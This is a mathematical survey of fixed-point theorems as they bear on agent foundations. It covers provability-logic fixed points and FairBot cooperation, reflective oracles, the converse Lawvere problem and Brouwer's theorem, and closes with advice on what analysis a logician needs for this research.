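Fixed points can contain letters other than p. For example, the solution of p ↔ (□p → q) is □q → q. The sentence B in the proof of Löb's theorem solves this equivalence with A in place of q, so B is equivalent to □A → A, the sentence that the proof starts from. Any sentence produced by this kind of self-reference is equivalent to one that PA can express without it.

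### Finding the formula by substitution

An equivalence of the form p ↔ □C(p) has the fixed point □C(⊤). For example, the fixed point of p ↔ □¬p is □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. Van Benthem (2024) presents de Jongh's argument for this in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*. A boxed formula that is true at a world stays true at all later worlds. So if □C(⊤) is true at a world, it is equivalent to ⊤ from there on, and substituting it for p has the same effect as substituting ⊤. If □C(⊤) is false at a world, the same reasoning applies to the last world where it is false on some branch.

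Most equations combine several boxes. For each box in turn, the procedure replaces that box by ⊤, solves the simpler equation, and substitutes the solution for p inside the original box. In "I am undecidable", replacing either □p or □¬p by ⊤ makes the right-hand side false, so both simpler equations have the solution ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p gives ¬□⊥ ∧ ¬□¬⊥. Since ¬⊥ is a tautology, □¬⊥ is provable, so the whole formula is equivalent to ⊥. Van Benthem adapts this procedure from Reidhaar-Olson's *A new proof of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic* (1990).

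### Why there is always exactly one solution

Because p occurs only inside boxes, the value of A(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at later worlds. Once we know those values, the equation determines the value of p at that world. A solution therefore exists, since we can fill in the values rank by rank. The solution is also unique, because if two solutions differed anywhere, there would be a last world where they differed. They would agree at all later worlds, so the equation would give them the same value at that world too.

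Van Benthem compares this with the recursion theorem of set theory, which shows in the same way that a recursive definition describes exactly one function. The argument works for any rule that depends only on later worlds, so the rule need not be continuous. The argument also does not require compactness, because it computes each value directly instead of taking the limit of a convergent subsequence.

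In fact GL lacks a compactness property that many other modal logics have. Write ◇A for ¬□¬A, which is true at a world if A is true at some later world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the infinite set of formulas

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

Any finite number of them can be true together at the start of a long enough chain, but all of them together would require an endless chain.

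The equation p ↔ ¬p is not modalized, and it has no solution at any world because p would have to differ from itself there. The equation p ↔ p isn't modalized either, and every formula solves it. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic expresses truth, so the liar sentence cannot be written in arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can express provability, and the truth of □p at a world depends only on p at later worlds.

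An equation can have a unique solution that no formula in its language defines. Van Benthem reports an example from de Jongh that replaces the box with the operator "in most later worlds". On a single chain, the equation "p is true if and only if p is false in most later worlds" makes p true at exactly the worlds of odd rank, but no formula built from this operator defines the odd ranks. The substitution procedure fails because a statement of the form "in most later worlds, q" can be true at one world and false at a later one.

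Logicians have also studied how much of GL the theorem needs. Visser (2021), in *Cyclic Henkin Logic*, drops the principle □A → □□A and still obtains fixed points for all modalized formulas, using formulas that can loop back to themselves. Litak (2017), in *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack*, works with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "A or not A". In any algebra for this logic where □A → □□A holds, Löb's axiom holds exactly when every modalized equation has a solution. In the much weaker systems of *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (2026), certain fixed points still imply Löb's theorem, but Löb's theorem no longer guarantees fixed points.

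### Cooperation by proof

Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each receive 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other loses 1. Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, let programs that can read each other's source code play this game once. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, let p mean that one cooperates and q that the other does. Then

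p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

At rank 0 both boxes are true, so both programs cooperate. At any world of higher rank, both programs cooperate at all later worlds, so they cooperate at that world too. The only solution is that both cooperate, and PA proves that they do.

Both programs cooperate. PA proves that if a proof of p ∧ q exists, then each program finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. That is, PA proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), so by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q. Both searches therefore succeed. This rules out mutual defection, although it seems consistent for both programs to defect because neither finds a proof.

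The result depends on what the programs do by default. Suppose each program defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. The same equations then hold with defection in place of cooperation, so both programs defect. This rule leads to a worse outcome than FairBot's, even though it looks more generous.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA cannot prove this about FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥ is true, so it cooperates at rank 0 and defects at all higher ranks, and PA cannot rule out rank 0 because it cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, which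 proves that FairBot defects. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

### Why reflective-oracle agents defect

Suppose two of Fallenstein and colleagues' agents play the same game with a shared reflective oracle. We add 1 to each payoff and divide by 4 to fit the payoffs into the range from 0 to 1. Defecting then earns 0.25 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. With defection as action 1, the machine E that compares the two actions outputs 1 with probability (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. This is above 1/2, so the oracle always answers 1, and both agents defect.

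The different decision rules explain most of the contrast. The reflective-oracle agent compares its actions while holding the opponent's program and action fixed, and picks the better one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it therefore defects whatever the oracle predicts. A program that made the same comparison by searching for proofs would also defect, since PA easily proves that 3 is greater than 2 and 0 is greater than −1. FairBot instead makes its action depend on what the opponent does in response to FairBot's own code, and never compares payoffs.

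The outcome also depends on the fixed-point theorem. Suppose two machines share a reflective oracle and follow FairBot's rule, so that each cooperates if the oracle answers yes when asked whether the other cooperates with probability above 1/2. Both may cooperate, both may defect, or each may cooperate with probability 1/2, as in the coordination game. The rule makes cooperation possible, but the result depends on which consistent oracle the machines share, whereas in provability logic there is only one solution.

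Cooperation between two FairBots is also stable, because they form a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If one player replaces FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so the first player's payoff falls from 2 to 0. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the resulting actions need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

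Proof search also does not guarantee that programs play well. In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player chooses heads if it can prove that the second chooses heads, the second chooses heads if it can prove that the first chooses tails, and each otherwise chooses tails. If p means "the first chooses heads" and q means "the second chooses heads", the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □¬p. Both letters are true at rank 0. At rank 1, p is true and q is false, and from rank 2 on both are false. So both players choose tails, and the second always loses. A reflective oracle would make both players choose at random. The modal solution is consistent, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the second player would win by choosing heads if the first still chose tails. Submitting a program that always chooses heads would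 not help the second player, because the first could prove this and choose heads too.

### Limited proof searches

A search for a proof may never end, so FairBot as defined is not an ordinary program. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes such players as having access to a halting oracle. Someone who knows the players' modal formulas can still use the ranks described above to work out quickly how they will play.

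Critch limited the search to proofs up to a given length and proved a corresponding version of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) checks the theory of programs that use this limited search in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs. Its FairBot, which searches proofs of up to k symbols, cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard ones. Earlier work by Berns covered only unlimited searches. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which also formalizes such games in Lean, describes an automated pipeline that reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes for nine programs.

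Duclaux and colleagues also showed that the limited FairBot defects against the program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, while that program cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must be the one that defects. The calculation by ranks gives the same result for unlimited searches.

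Limits on proof length make it hard for a program to prove that another program's search fails. A computer can confirm the failure by checking every proof up to the limit, but writing this check out as a proof may exceed the limit. PrudentBot could use a stronger theory to prove that a search fails, but a program with a limited search can only use a higher limit. Some outcomes therefore depend on the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, which is an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues list these outcomes as unresolved.

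### Modal and topological fixed points compared

| | Provability logic | Logical inductor | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A sentence, true or false at each world | Today's prices for finitely many sentences | An answer probability for every query |
| Condition | The letter p occurs only inside boxes | Orders vary continuously with today's prices | Allowed answers form non-empty convex sets, with a closed graph |
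| Unique? | Yes, up to provable equivalence | Not in general | No |
| How to find it | Substitution, or rank by rank | Search through rational prices for an approximate solution | No program computes one, but some are limit computable |
| The liar | "I am not provable" becomes "PA is consistent"; "I am not true" is not expressible | "My price today is below 1/2" gets a price close to 1/2 | The oracle answers with a fair coin |
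| Computing power | A program finds the formula, but agents that act on it need unlimited proof searches or a large enough limit | A program computes the prices, very slowly | The agents need an oracle that no program can compute |

The entries for uniqueness and for the liar are connected. In provability logic, the equation determines the truth value at each world from the values at later worlds, so the values can be found one at a time. Prices and answer probabilities have no such order and must be solved for simultaneously, but this also allows those theories to assign a definite number to a sentence about its own present price.

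### Modal fixed points as contractions

Repeated substitution also leads to the modal fixed point. We substitute any formula for p in A(p), then substitute the result for p in A(p), and so on. After n substitutions, the formula has the right values at least at all ranks below n. If A(p) is ¬□p and we start with ⊤, the first substitution gives ¬□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊥, and the second gives ¬□⊥, which is the fixed point. Van Benthem uses a version of this procedure to describe the fixed point level by level.

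In a given tree, let the distance between two different assignments of truth values to p be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the lowest rank at which they differ. A modalized formula gives the same results for both assignments up to and including rank n, so the map from assignments to results at least halves the distance between them. This makes the map a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. The space of assignments is also complete, meaning that sequences whose points get closer and closer together have limits. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the map therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to it. The theorem doesn't apply to the forecaster who repeatedly applied 1 − x, because that map leaves distances unchanged.

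The map from p to ¬p leaves distances unchanged too. It is continuous, and the set of all assignments is compact in the product topology, but the map has no fixed point. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the set is not convex.

*Non-Well-Founded Proofs for the Grzegorczyk Modal Logic* (2018) also uses contractions. It treats infinite proofs in a close relative of GL as points of a space with a similar kind of distance, and relies on Sibylla Prieß-Crampe's generalisation of Banach's theorem.

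### Provability logic in topological spaces

GL also has models in which the worlds are points of a topological space. Leo Esakia studied the reading in which ◇A is true at the limit points of the set where A is true, so □A is true at a point x if A is true at all points close enough to x, apart from x itself. He proved in 1981 that a space satisfies Löb's axiom exactly when it is scattered. A space is scattered if every non-empty set of its points contains an isolated point, which has no other points of the set arbitrarily close to it and plays the role of a last world.

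For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … together with their limit 0 form a scattered space. Every point except 0 is isolated, so every formula □A is true at those points, and the solution of p ↔ ¬□p is false. Since p is false at points arbitrarily close to 0, □p is false at 0 and p is true. As before, the solution is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

The interval [0, 1] is not scattered, and Gödel's equation has no solution there, although every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point. Suppose there were a solution, and let P be the set of points where p is true and Q the rest. The equation requires P to be the set of limit points of Q. The limit points of any set in [0, 1] form a closed set, so P is closed and Q is open. If Q contained a point, it would also contain all nearby points of the interval, so that point would be a limit point of Q and belong to P as well, which is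 impossible. If Q were empty, it would have no limit points, so P would be empty too, but P and Q together make up the whole interval.

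## Whether diagonal arguments and Brouwer's theorem have a common source

The diagonal lemma constructs its fixed point by self-reference, while Brouwer's theorem relies on continuity and gives no construction. In 1969 F. William Lawvere published a theorem that covers the diagonal lemma, Cantor's theorem and many other diagonal arguments. In 2017 Garrabrant asked whether Brouwer's theorem could also follow from Lawvere's theorem.

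### Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere's theorem concerns a table with one row and one column for every element of a set X, and with entries from a set Y. Row x is a function from X to Y that sends each z to h(x, z), the entry in column z. The theorem states that if every function from X to Y appears as a row, then every function f from Y to itself has a fixed point.

The proof has three steps:

1. Let s(x) = f(h(x, x)), which applies f to each entry on the diagonal.
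2. Since s is a function from X to Y, it is some row a, so h(a, z) = s(z) for every z.
3. Setting z = a gives h(a, a) = s(a) = f(h(a, a)), so h(a, a) is a fixed point of f.

Cantor's theorem, that no set has enough elements to label each of its subsets with a different one, follows when Y is {0, 1}. A function from X to {0, 1} describes a subset of X, so labelling every subset with an element of X would give a table with every such function as a row. The map that swaps 0 and 1 would then have a fixed point, but it has none.

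If Y has two or more elements, some map from Y to itself has no fixed point, so no such table exists. Andrej Bauer's blog post *On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (2007) warns that the theorem can therefore look trivial. The theorem becomes useful when restricted to certain functions, such as continuous or computable ones. The table then needs only those functions as rows, and f has a fixed point whenever s is one of them.

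For the diagonal lemma, let the rows and columns be formulas with one free variable, and let the entry in row B and column C be the sentence B(⌜C⌝). For a property A, let f turn a sentence S into A(⌜S⌝). Then s(C) is the sentence A(⌜C(⌜C⌝)⌝). Up to provable equivalence, s is the row of the formula called B in the first section's proof. This row meets the diagonal at the sentence D, which F proves equivalent to A(⌜D⌝). The rows don't include every function from formulas to sentences, but the argument needs only the row for s.

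### A space that contains every policy

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. This is known as the converse Lawvere problem. One can also state it in terms of tables, by asking whether there is a continuous function h from X × X to [0, 1] such that every continuous function from X to [0, 1] is a row h(x, ·) for some x in X.

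Such a table would prove Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. If f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, then s(x) = f(h(x, x)) is continuous, so s is a row of the table, and step 3 gives a fixed point of f.

Garrabrant was mainly interested in agents that observe one another. Suppose each point of X is an agent with two possible actions, and h(x, z) is the probability that agent x takes the first action when it meets agent z. Continuity means that a small change in either agent changes this probability only a little. The condition on rows means that every continuous policy towards other agents is the policy of some agent. One of these agents, when it meets z, takes the first action with the same probability that z takes the second action when z meets a copy of itself. When this agent meets its own copy, it must therefore take each action with probability 1/2.

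A commenter objected that continuous agents can't play Matching Pennies perfectly, because the best reply jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2.

Cantor's argument doesn't rule out such a space, because the argument needs a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself without a fixed point, and by Brouwer's theorem there is none. It does rule out the same kind of table with entries on a circle, since a half turn of the circle moves every point. Any successful construction must therefore use some property of the interval that the circle lacks.

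### Spaces that cannot work

Bauer's 2007 post had already asked the question for the real line, and a commenter replied that no such map exists. This is easiest to see for X = [0, 1]. Since h is continuous on a compact square, there is a distance δ over which no row changes by more than 1/2, so a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 within a distance of δ can't be a row. On the real line, δ may have to shrink for rows further from 0, but a single continuous function can climb between n and n + 1 for every positive integer n, steeply enough each time to differ from all the rows between −n and n.

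David Simmons, commenting on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, extended this argument to every locally compact Polish space. (A Polish space is a space whose topology comes from a complete metric and that has a countable set of points arbitrarily close to every point. It is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood.) Simmons also proved that no metric space works if "continuous" is replaced throughout by "uniformly continuous", which means that for each ε the same δ must work at every point.

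Even a limited range of policies can require very long descriptions. Suppose agents are infinite strings of bits, and consider the yes-or-no policies that depend on only the first 10 bits of the other agent. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such policies, so for some agents, one has to read at least 1,024 bits to know which policy they follow.

Garrabrant first asked for a continuous one-to-one correspondence between agents and policies, with a continuous inverse. Sam Eisenstat proved this impossible. If one existed, the row a would depend continuously on f, and so would the fixed point h(a, a) of f. But if f maps x to x + t, cut off at 0 and 1, its only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the fixed point jumps as t passes 0.

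### Agents that mirror their opponents

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017), Garrabrant asks for a stronger property. The map from agents to their policies is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from agents to policies, some agent x has the policy g(x). This implies the original condition, because g may assign the same policy to every agent.

The stronger property would give an agent that always treats others as they treat it. Let g(x) be the policy "treat every z as z treats x". The property would provide an agent b whose policy is g(b), so h(b, z) = h(z, b) for every z. The original condition guarantees only that, for each agent x, some agent has the policy g(x), and that agent need not be x.

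This agent is fairer than the FairBot of provability logic, which can defect against an opponent that cooperates with it. There is also an "UnfairBot" u, with h(u, z) = 1 − h(z, u) for every z. When the two play each other, their probabilities of cooperating must be equal and add up to 1, so both are 1/2.

For Brouwer's theorem in n dimensions, the table's entries would have to be points of an n-dimensional ball or cube, and every continuous function from X to that shape would have to be a row. A solution for [0, 1] would be enough if X also had a continuous map onto Xⁿ, the space of lists of n points of X. Each point of X would then correspond to n rows of the table for [0, 1], which together form a function from X to the cube.

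### Eisenstat's answer with a reflective oracle

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat 2017) replaces continuity with computability. X is now the set of natural numbers, which encode programs with a reflective oracle. A function g from X to [0, 1] is computable if some program, given n, always outputs 0 or 1 and outputs 1 with probability g(n).

Without the oracle, a similar table for whole-number functions fails. If a program could compute a table h with every computable function as a row, the function h(n, n) + 1 would be computable but differ from every row. Universal Turing machines avoid the contradiction because some programs never halt, which leaves blanks in the table.

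A reflective oracle fills the blank entries in the table with the completed probabilities described earlier. Let h(i, n) be the completed probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. A program with the oracle can output 1 with exactly this probability and is certain to halt, so the whole table is computable with the oracle. Completion doesn't change the probabilities for a program that always outputs 0 or 1, so every computable function is a row of the table.

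The ubiquitous version also holds, by Kleene's recursion theorem. If g computably assigns a policy to every program, we can write a program that obtains its own code number i and follows the policy g(i). The agent that mirrors its opponents therefore exists in this setting. When it meets its own copy, the condition reduces to h(b, b) = h(b, b), so the result depends on the oracle.

Eisenstat then derives Brouwer's theorem for a continuous function f from the cube [0, 1]ᵐ to itself. The function f may not be computable, but an ordinary oracle can store which small boxes f maps into which intervals. A reflective oracle also exists for machines that can consult this stored information. Each number now encodes m programs, so the entries of the table are points of the cube. The function f(h(n, n)) is computable with the reflective oracle, so it is a row of the table, and Lawvere's argument gives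 a fixed point of f.

As Eisenstat acknowledges, this proof is circular, because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The proof also leaves the topological questions open. Eisenstat nevertheless considers the computable version equally satisfying for the study of reflective agents.

### McCallum's two claims

McCallum (2020) claims in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* that the topological problem has no solution if the space of functions has the exponential topology. Because Lawvere's argument is constructive, any non-computable information in a fixed point must already be in the table. McCallum chooses a model of RCA₀ that contains a coded copy of the table but in which weak König's lemma fails. McCallum then takes a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself that has no fixed point in the model, which would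 contradict Lawvere's theorem.

This step fails because Brouwer's theorem requires weak König's lemma for a square but not for an interval. Using a square would avoid this objection but prove less. If a table of points of the square had every continuous function as a row, the first coordinates of those points would form a table that solves the problem for [0, 1]. Ruling out a table for the square would therefore not rule out one for the interval.

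McCallum also claims a positive result for a modified problem. The points are uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s, with one position for every countable ordinal. These strings label both the rows and the columns, but with different topologies. A neighbourhood can fix any countable initial part of a row's string, but only finitely many positions of a column's string, because the columns have the product topology.

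A continuous map from the rows onto all continuous functions of the columns is easy to find. In the rows' topology, any rule that uses only the first infinite sequence of digits is continuous, and there are as many such sequences as there are continuous functions of the columns. But Lawvere's argument uses h(x, x), where x is both a row and a column. This function of x could be continuous in the rows' topology but not in the columns', and then s might not be a row. McCallum therefore adds a condition that implies h(x, x) is continuous in the columns' topology. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that the existence of the continuous map does not guarantee this condition.

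No such table can meet the condition. If h(x, x) is continuous in the product topology, finitely many digits of x are enough to estimate it to within 1/4. Let u(x) be 1 if the estimate is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Then u is continuous, because it depends on only finitely many digits, and it differs from h(x, x) at every x. If u were row a, then u(a) would equal h(a, a), which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a ball of any dimension, with two opposite points of the ball in place of 0 and 1, so McCallum's positive result is false as stated.

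The answer to the original problem is no for the real line and the other spaces that Simmons's argument covers, and yes for functions computable with a reflective oracle. The problem still appears to be open for topological spaces in general. The 2025 survey describes McCallum's approach without reproducing the proofs, and there seems to be no later published solution.

### A universe with countably many real numbers

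*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own sets, functions and logic, in which the natural numbers can serve as X. The law of excluded middle ("A or not A") and the axiom of countable choice both fail in this topos. The construction depends on a special sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1]. Roughly, a function exists in the topos only if a single program can compute it from every oracle that represents μ.

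Cantor proved that no sequence contains all real numbers by showing how to construct a number missing from any given sequence. To avoid a first term a in [0, 1], we can restrict the search to [0, 1/5] if a is above 2/5, or to [4/5, 1] if a is below 3/5. We then avoid the second term in the same way inside the smaller interval, and so on. If a is 1/2, both choices are allowed, and a program given only approximations to a may choose differently for different approximations. The program finds a missing number for any oracle that represents the sequence, but the number may differ between oracles for the same sequence.

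Joseph Miller used this weakness to construct a sequence μ. If program n computes the same number in [0, 1] from every oracle for μ, then that number is μ(n), the n-th term of the sequence. For example, a program can obtain its own code number n and compute 1 − μ(n). It gets the same result from every oracle for μ, so μ(n) = 1 − μ(n), and μ(n) is 1/2.

The existence proof uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem. For any sequence a and program n, let Jₙ be the smallest closed interval containing every result that the program's output leaves possible, across all oracles that represent a. If the program computes the same number from every such oracle, Jₙ is that single point. If it never outputs anything, Jₙ is all of [0, 1]. Let F(a) be the set of all sequences whose n-th term lies in Jₙ for every n. These sets are non-empty and convex, and F has a closed graph, so some μ lies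 in F(μ). The rules for a reflective oracle similarly fix the answer where a machine determines it and allow a range where it doesn't.

In the topos, μ is a list of all numbers in [0, 1], and Bauer and Hanson turn it into a list of all real numbers. Other toposes also contain only countably many real numbers when seen from outside, but this is the first known one that contains a list of them. Cantor's theorem about sequences of 0s and 1s still holds there, because swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point.

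The topos also contains a list of all sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. Such a sequence is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1], so the list is the table that Lawvere's theorem requires. Every map from [0, 1] to itself in the topos therefore has a fixed point. Bauer and Hanson get the same result for cubes of any finite dimension and for the infinite-dimensional cube by encoding several numbers as one. Their proof, like Eisenstat's, uses Kakutani's theorem to obtain the table before deriving Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's.

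These fixed points contain information that constructive mathematics cannot generally provide. For a real number t, take a fixed point y of the earlier map that adds t and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. By approximating y, we can establish either that y > 1/3, so t cannot be negative, or that y < 2/3, so t cannot be positive. Every real number in this universe is therefore at least 0 or at most 0, which has no general constructive proof. Lawvere's three steps are constructive, so the extra information must come from μ.

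## What a reader trained in logic has to learn

A course in mathematical logic prepares a reader for the diagonal lemma, Löb's theorem and programs that query an oracle about themselves. It usually leaves out the analysis needed to prove that logical inductors and reflective oracles exist. Those proofs use continuity, convexity, and compactness for spaces of numbers instead of spaces of truth values.

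### What the reading lists contain

The forum post *MIRI research guide* lists *Computability and Logic*, by Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, as MIRI's recommended logic text. The book covers Turing machines, first-order logic, the compactness theorem, Gödel's theorems and provability logic, but not Brouwer's theorem. MCMP's *Learning Mathematical Philosophy*, a self-study list from a research centre in Munich, begins with a guide to logic textbooks, lecture notes on propositional and predicate logic, and notes on set theory.

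Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* lists set theory, computability, logic and probability among the basics. It puts topology near the end, among subjects that Soares calls useful but "not necessary" for understanding MIRI's active research, and has no heading for real analysis. Yet it recommends Christiano and colleagues' paper on the probability of truth, whose main proof uses Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions. MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and it still describes a formal theory of logical uncertainty as nonexistent.

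Some later lists include more subjects. *Agent Foundations*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the ideal candidate for one research stream knows the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis.

A few reading lists are thin evidence, but they suggest that someone can work through a respectable logic curriculum without meeting either fixed-point theorem.

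### Where the proofs use analysis

| Step in a proof | What the reader needs | Closest idea in logic |
|---|---|---|
| The map fix, which adjusts a logical inductor's prices, is continuous on a cube, so it has a fixed point | Brouwer's theorem | None; the diagonal lemma needs neither continuity nor convexity |
| Rational prices near the fixed point are good enough | Density (there are rational points arbitrarily close to every point) and continuity | A search that halts because a solution exists |
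| The space of oracles is compact | Tychonoff's theorem | The compactness theorem and König's lemma |
| The graph of the correspondence is closed | Convergence in the product topology | A formula contains only finitely many letters |
| Checking sequences is enough | A distance on a countable product | One can list all programs |
| Some oracle is consistent with its own answers | Convexity and the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem | None |

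### From the compactness theorem to compact spaces

The compactness theorem is the best place for a logician to start. It states that all the formulas in a set Γ can be true together if those in every finite subset of Γ can. For propositional logic with letters p₁, p₂, p₃, …, one proof uses a tree whose nodes at level n assign truth values to the first n letters. We delete a node if it makes a formula in Γ false. Some node survives at every level, because the first n letters give only finitely many formulas up to equivalence. The remaining tree has an infinite path by König's lemma, and that path makes every formula in Γ true.

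Almost the same proof works for lists of numbers between 0 and 1. A node at level n now places each of the first n numbers in an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, so level 3 has 512 nodes instead of 8. We replace Γ with a list of conditions, each about finitely many of the numbers, and delete a node at level n if no point in its intervals meets the first n conditions. If every finite set of the conditions can hold together, there is again an infinite path. The path narrows each number down to a single value, and the resulting point meets all the conditions, provided that any condition met by every point of a convergent sequence is also met by the limit.

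Logicians have to check that the sets are closed, because this holds automatically for truth values but not for numbers. Any finite number of the conditions x > 0, x ≤ 1/2, x ≤ 1/4, x ≤ 1/8, … can hold together, but no real number meets them all, because the strict inequality x > 0 fails in the limit. In first-order logic, an infinitesimal x can satisfy the whole list, as in the worlds to which Christiano and colleagues' valuation gives weight. A proof about real prices or probabilities can't use an infinitesimal, so it needs the sets to be closed.

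Continuity also appears in computability theory. A program that reads an infinite string has read only finitely many digits by the time it prints one, so each output digit depends on finitely many input digits. If the program never stops printing, this means that the function it computes is continuous in the product topology.

Convexity is the new condition. Without it, a continuous map on a compact space can lack a fixed point, as the map from p to ¬p does in provability logic.

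### A study order with tests

The forum sequence *Fixed Points* contains about 30 exercises in three sets, on topological, diagonal and iterative fixed points. Garrabrant wrote them with Eisenstat's help. They require little more than a first course in each subject, and readers can take the sets in any order. The sequence lists the topological set first, but a logician will probably find it easier to start with diagonalization and end with topology.

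The material on diagonalization should be mostly review. Readers can test themselves by constructing a sentence equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2" and explaining why arithmetic can express it if a program computes the prices. *Computability and Logic* contains everything needed.

The reader next needs the fixed-point theorems associated with iteration, which include Banach's, for maps that shrink distances, and Tarski's, for maps that preserve an ordering. Logicians know Tarski's kind from inductive definitions and from Kripke's theory of truth, where each stage adds truth values and never withdraws any. A good test is to prove that every increasing function f from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, even if f has jumps. Let s be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s), so s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)),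 so f(s) is one of these x, and f(s) ≤ s. Tarski's theorem doesn't help with a logical inductor's prices, because a trader may buy less as the price rises, so the map that adjusts prices need not be increasing.

A logician needs some analysis in n dimensions before learning the topological fixed-point theorems. A course at Trinity College Dublin (2018) reviews that analysis, then introduces correspondences and simplices, and finishes with Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem. Kim Border's textbook *Fixed Point Theorems with Applications to Economics and Game Theory* (1985) covers similar ground.

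A reader who understands Brouwer's theorem should be able to derive the Poincaré–Miranda theorem from it, which extends the intermediate value theorem to n dimensions. Let f₁, …, fₙ be continuous functions on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, with each fᵢ at least 0 where xᵢ = 0 and at most 0 where xᵢ = 1. Then all the fᵢ are zero at some point in the cube. The proof uses the map that adds fᵢ(x) to each xᵢ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, exactly as a logical inductor's price map does with the trader's order. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has a fixed point. Every fᵢ is zero there, because if fᵢ were positive, xᵢ would have to be 1, where fᵢ is at most 0, and if fᵢ were negative, xᵢ would have to be 0, where fᵢ is at least 0.

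A reader who has learned Kakutani's theorem should be able to use it to prove that every finite two-player game has a Nash equilibrium. The proof applies the theorem to the map F that assigns to each pair of mixed strategies (x, y) the set of all pairs (x′, y′) in which x′ is a best reply to y and y′ is a best reply to x.

- A best reply always exists, because one of the finitely many pure strategies earns the most.
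- A mixture of best replies is also a best reply, so the values of F are convex.
- A best reply earns at least as much as each pure strategy. This is a non-strict inequality between continuous functions, so it carries over to limits, and the graph is closed.

A fixed point of F is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

The last stage is the product topology, for which any general topology textbook is enough. A reader is ready for the existence proof of reflective oracles once they can explain why, for infinite lists of numbers in [0, 1], the sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … is a continuous function of the list and the least upper bound of all the xₖ is not. The sum is continuous, although it depends on every coordinate, because the coordinates after the m-th contribute at most 2⁻ᵐ. The least upper bound is not continuous because it equals 1 for every list with a single 1 and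 0s elsewhere, but as the 1 moves further along, these lists converge to the list of zeros, whose least upper bound is 0.

### How much of this is worth learning

A 2019 update to Soares's guide quotes two answers Garrabrant gives to people who ask what mathematics they need for this kind of research. The first is that introductory classes in every subfield help, and later classes help much less. The second is to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". Garrabrant considers the answers very similar because the main theorems come from all over mathematics: Gödel's from logic, Brouwer's from topology, Banach's from analysis, Sperner's lemma from combinatorics and Lawvere's theorem from algebra.

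Soares argues for learning things when one needs them. The guide advises readers to learn the basics, choose one topic that interests them and study it in depth, alternating between research papers and textbooks, and not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* opens with general mathematical background and notes that its compiler has not read every entry from cover to cover.

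Garrabrant and Soares both argue from personal experience, and neither compares how people fare under the two approaches. Soares's advice seems the better fit for a reader who only wants to follow the existence proofs. That reader can accept the theorems of Brouwer and of Fan and Glicksberg as given, and learn only what is needed to check their conditions. Neither existence proof uses Banach's or Tarski's theorem. A reader who wants to know how hard the fixed points are to compute has more reason to study how the theorems are proved, because the question depends on those proofs. The class PPAD, for example, comes from the path-following argument behind Sperner's lemma.

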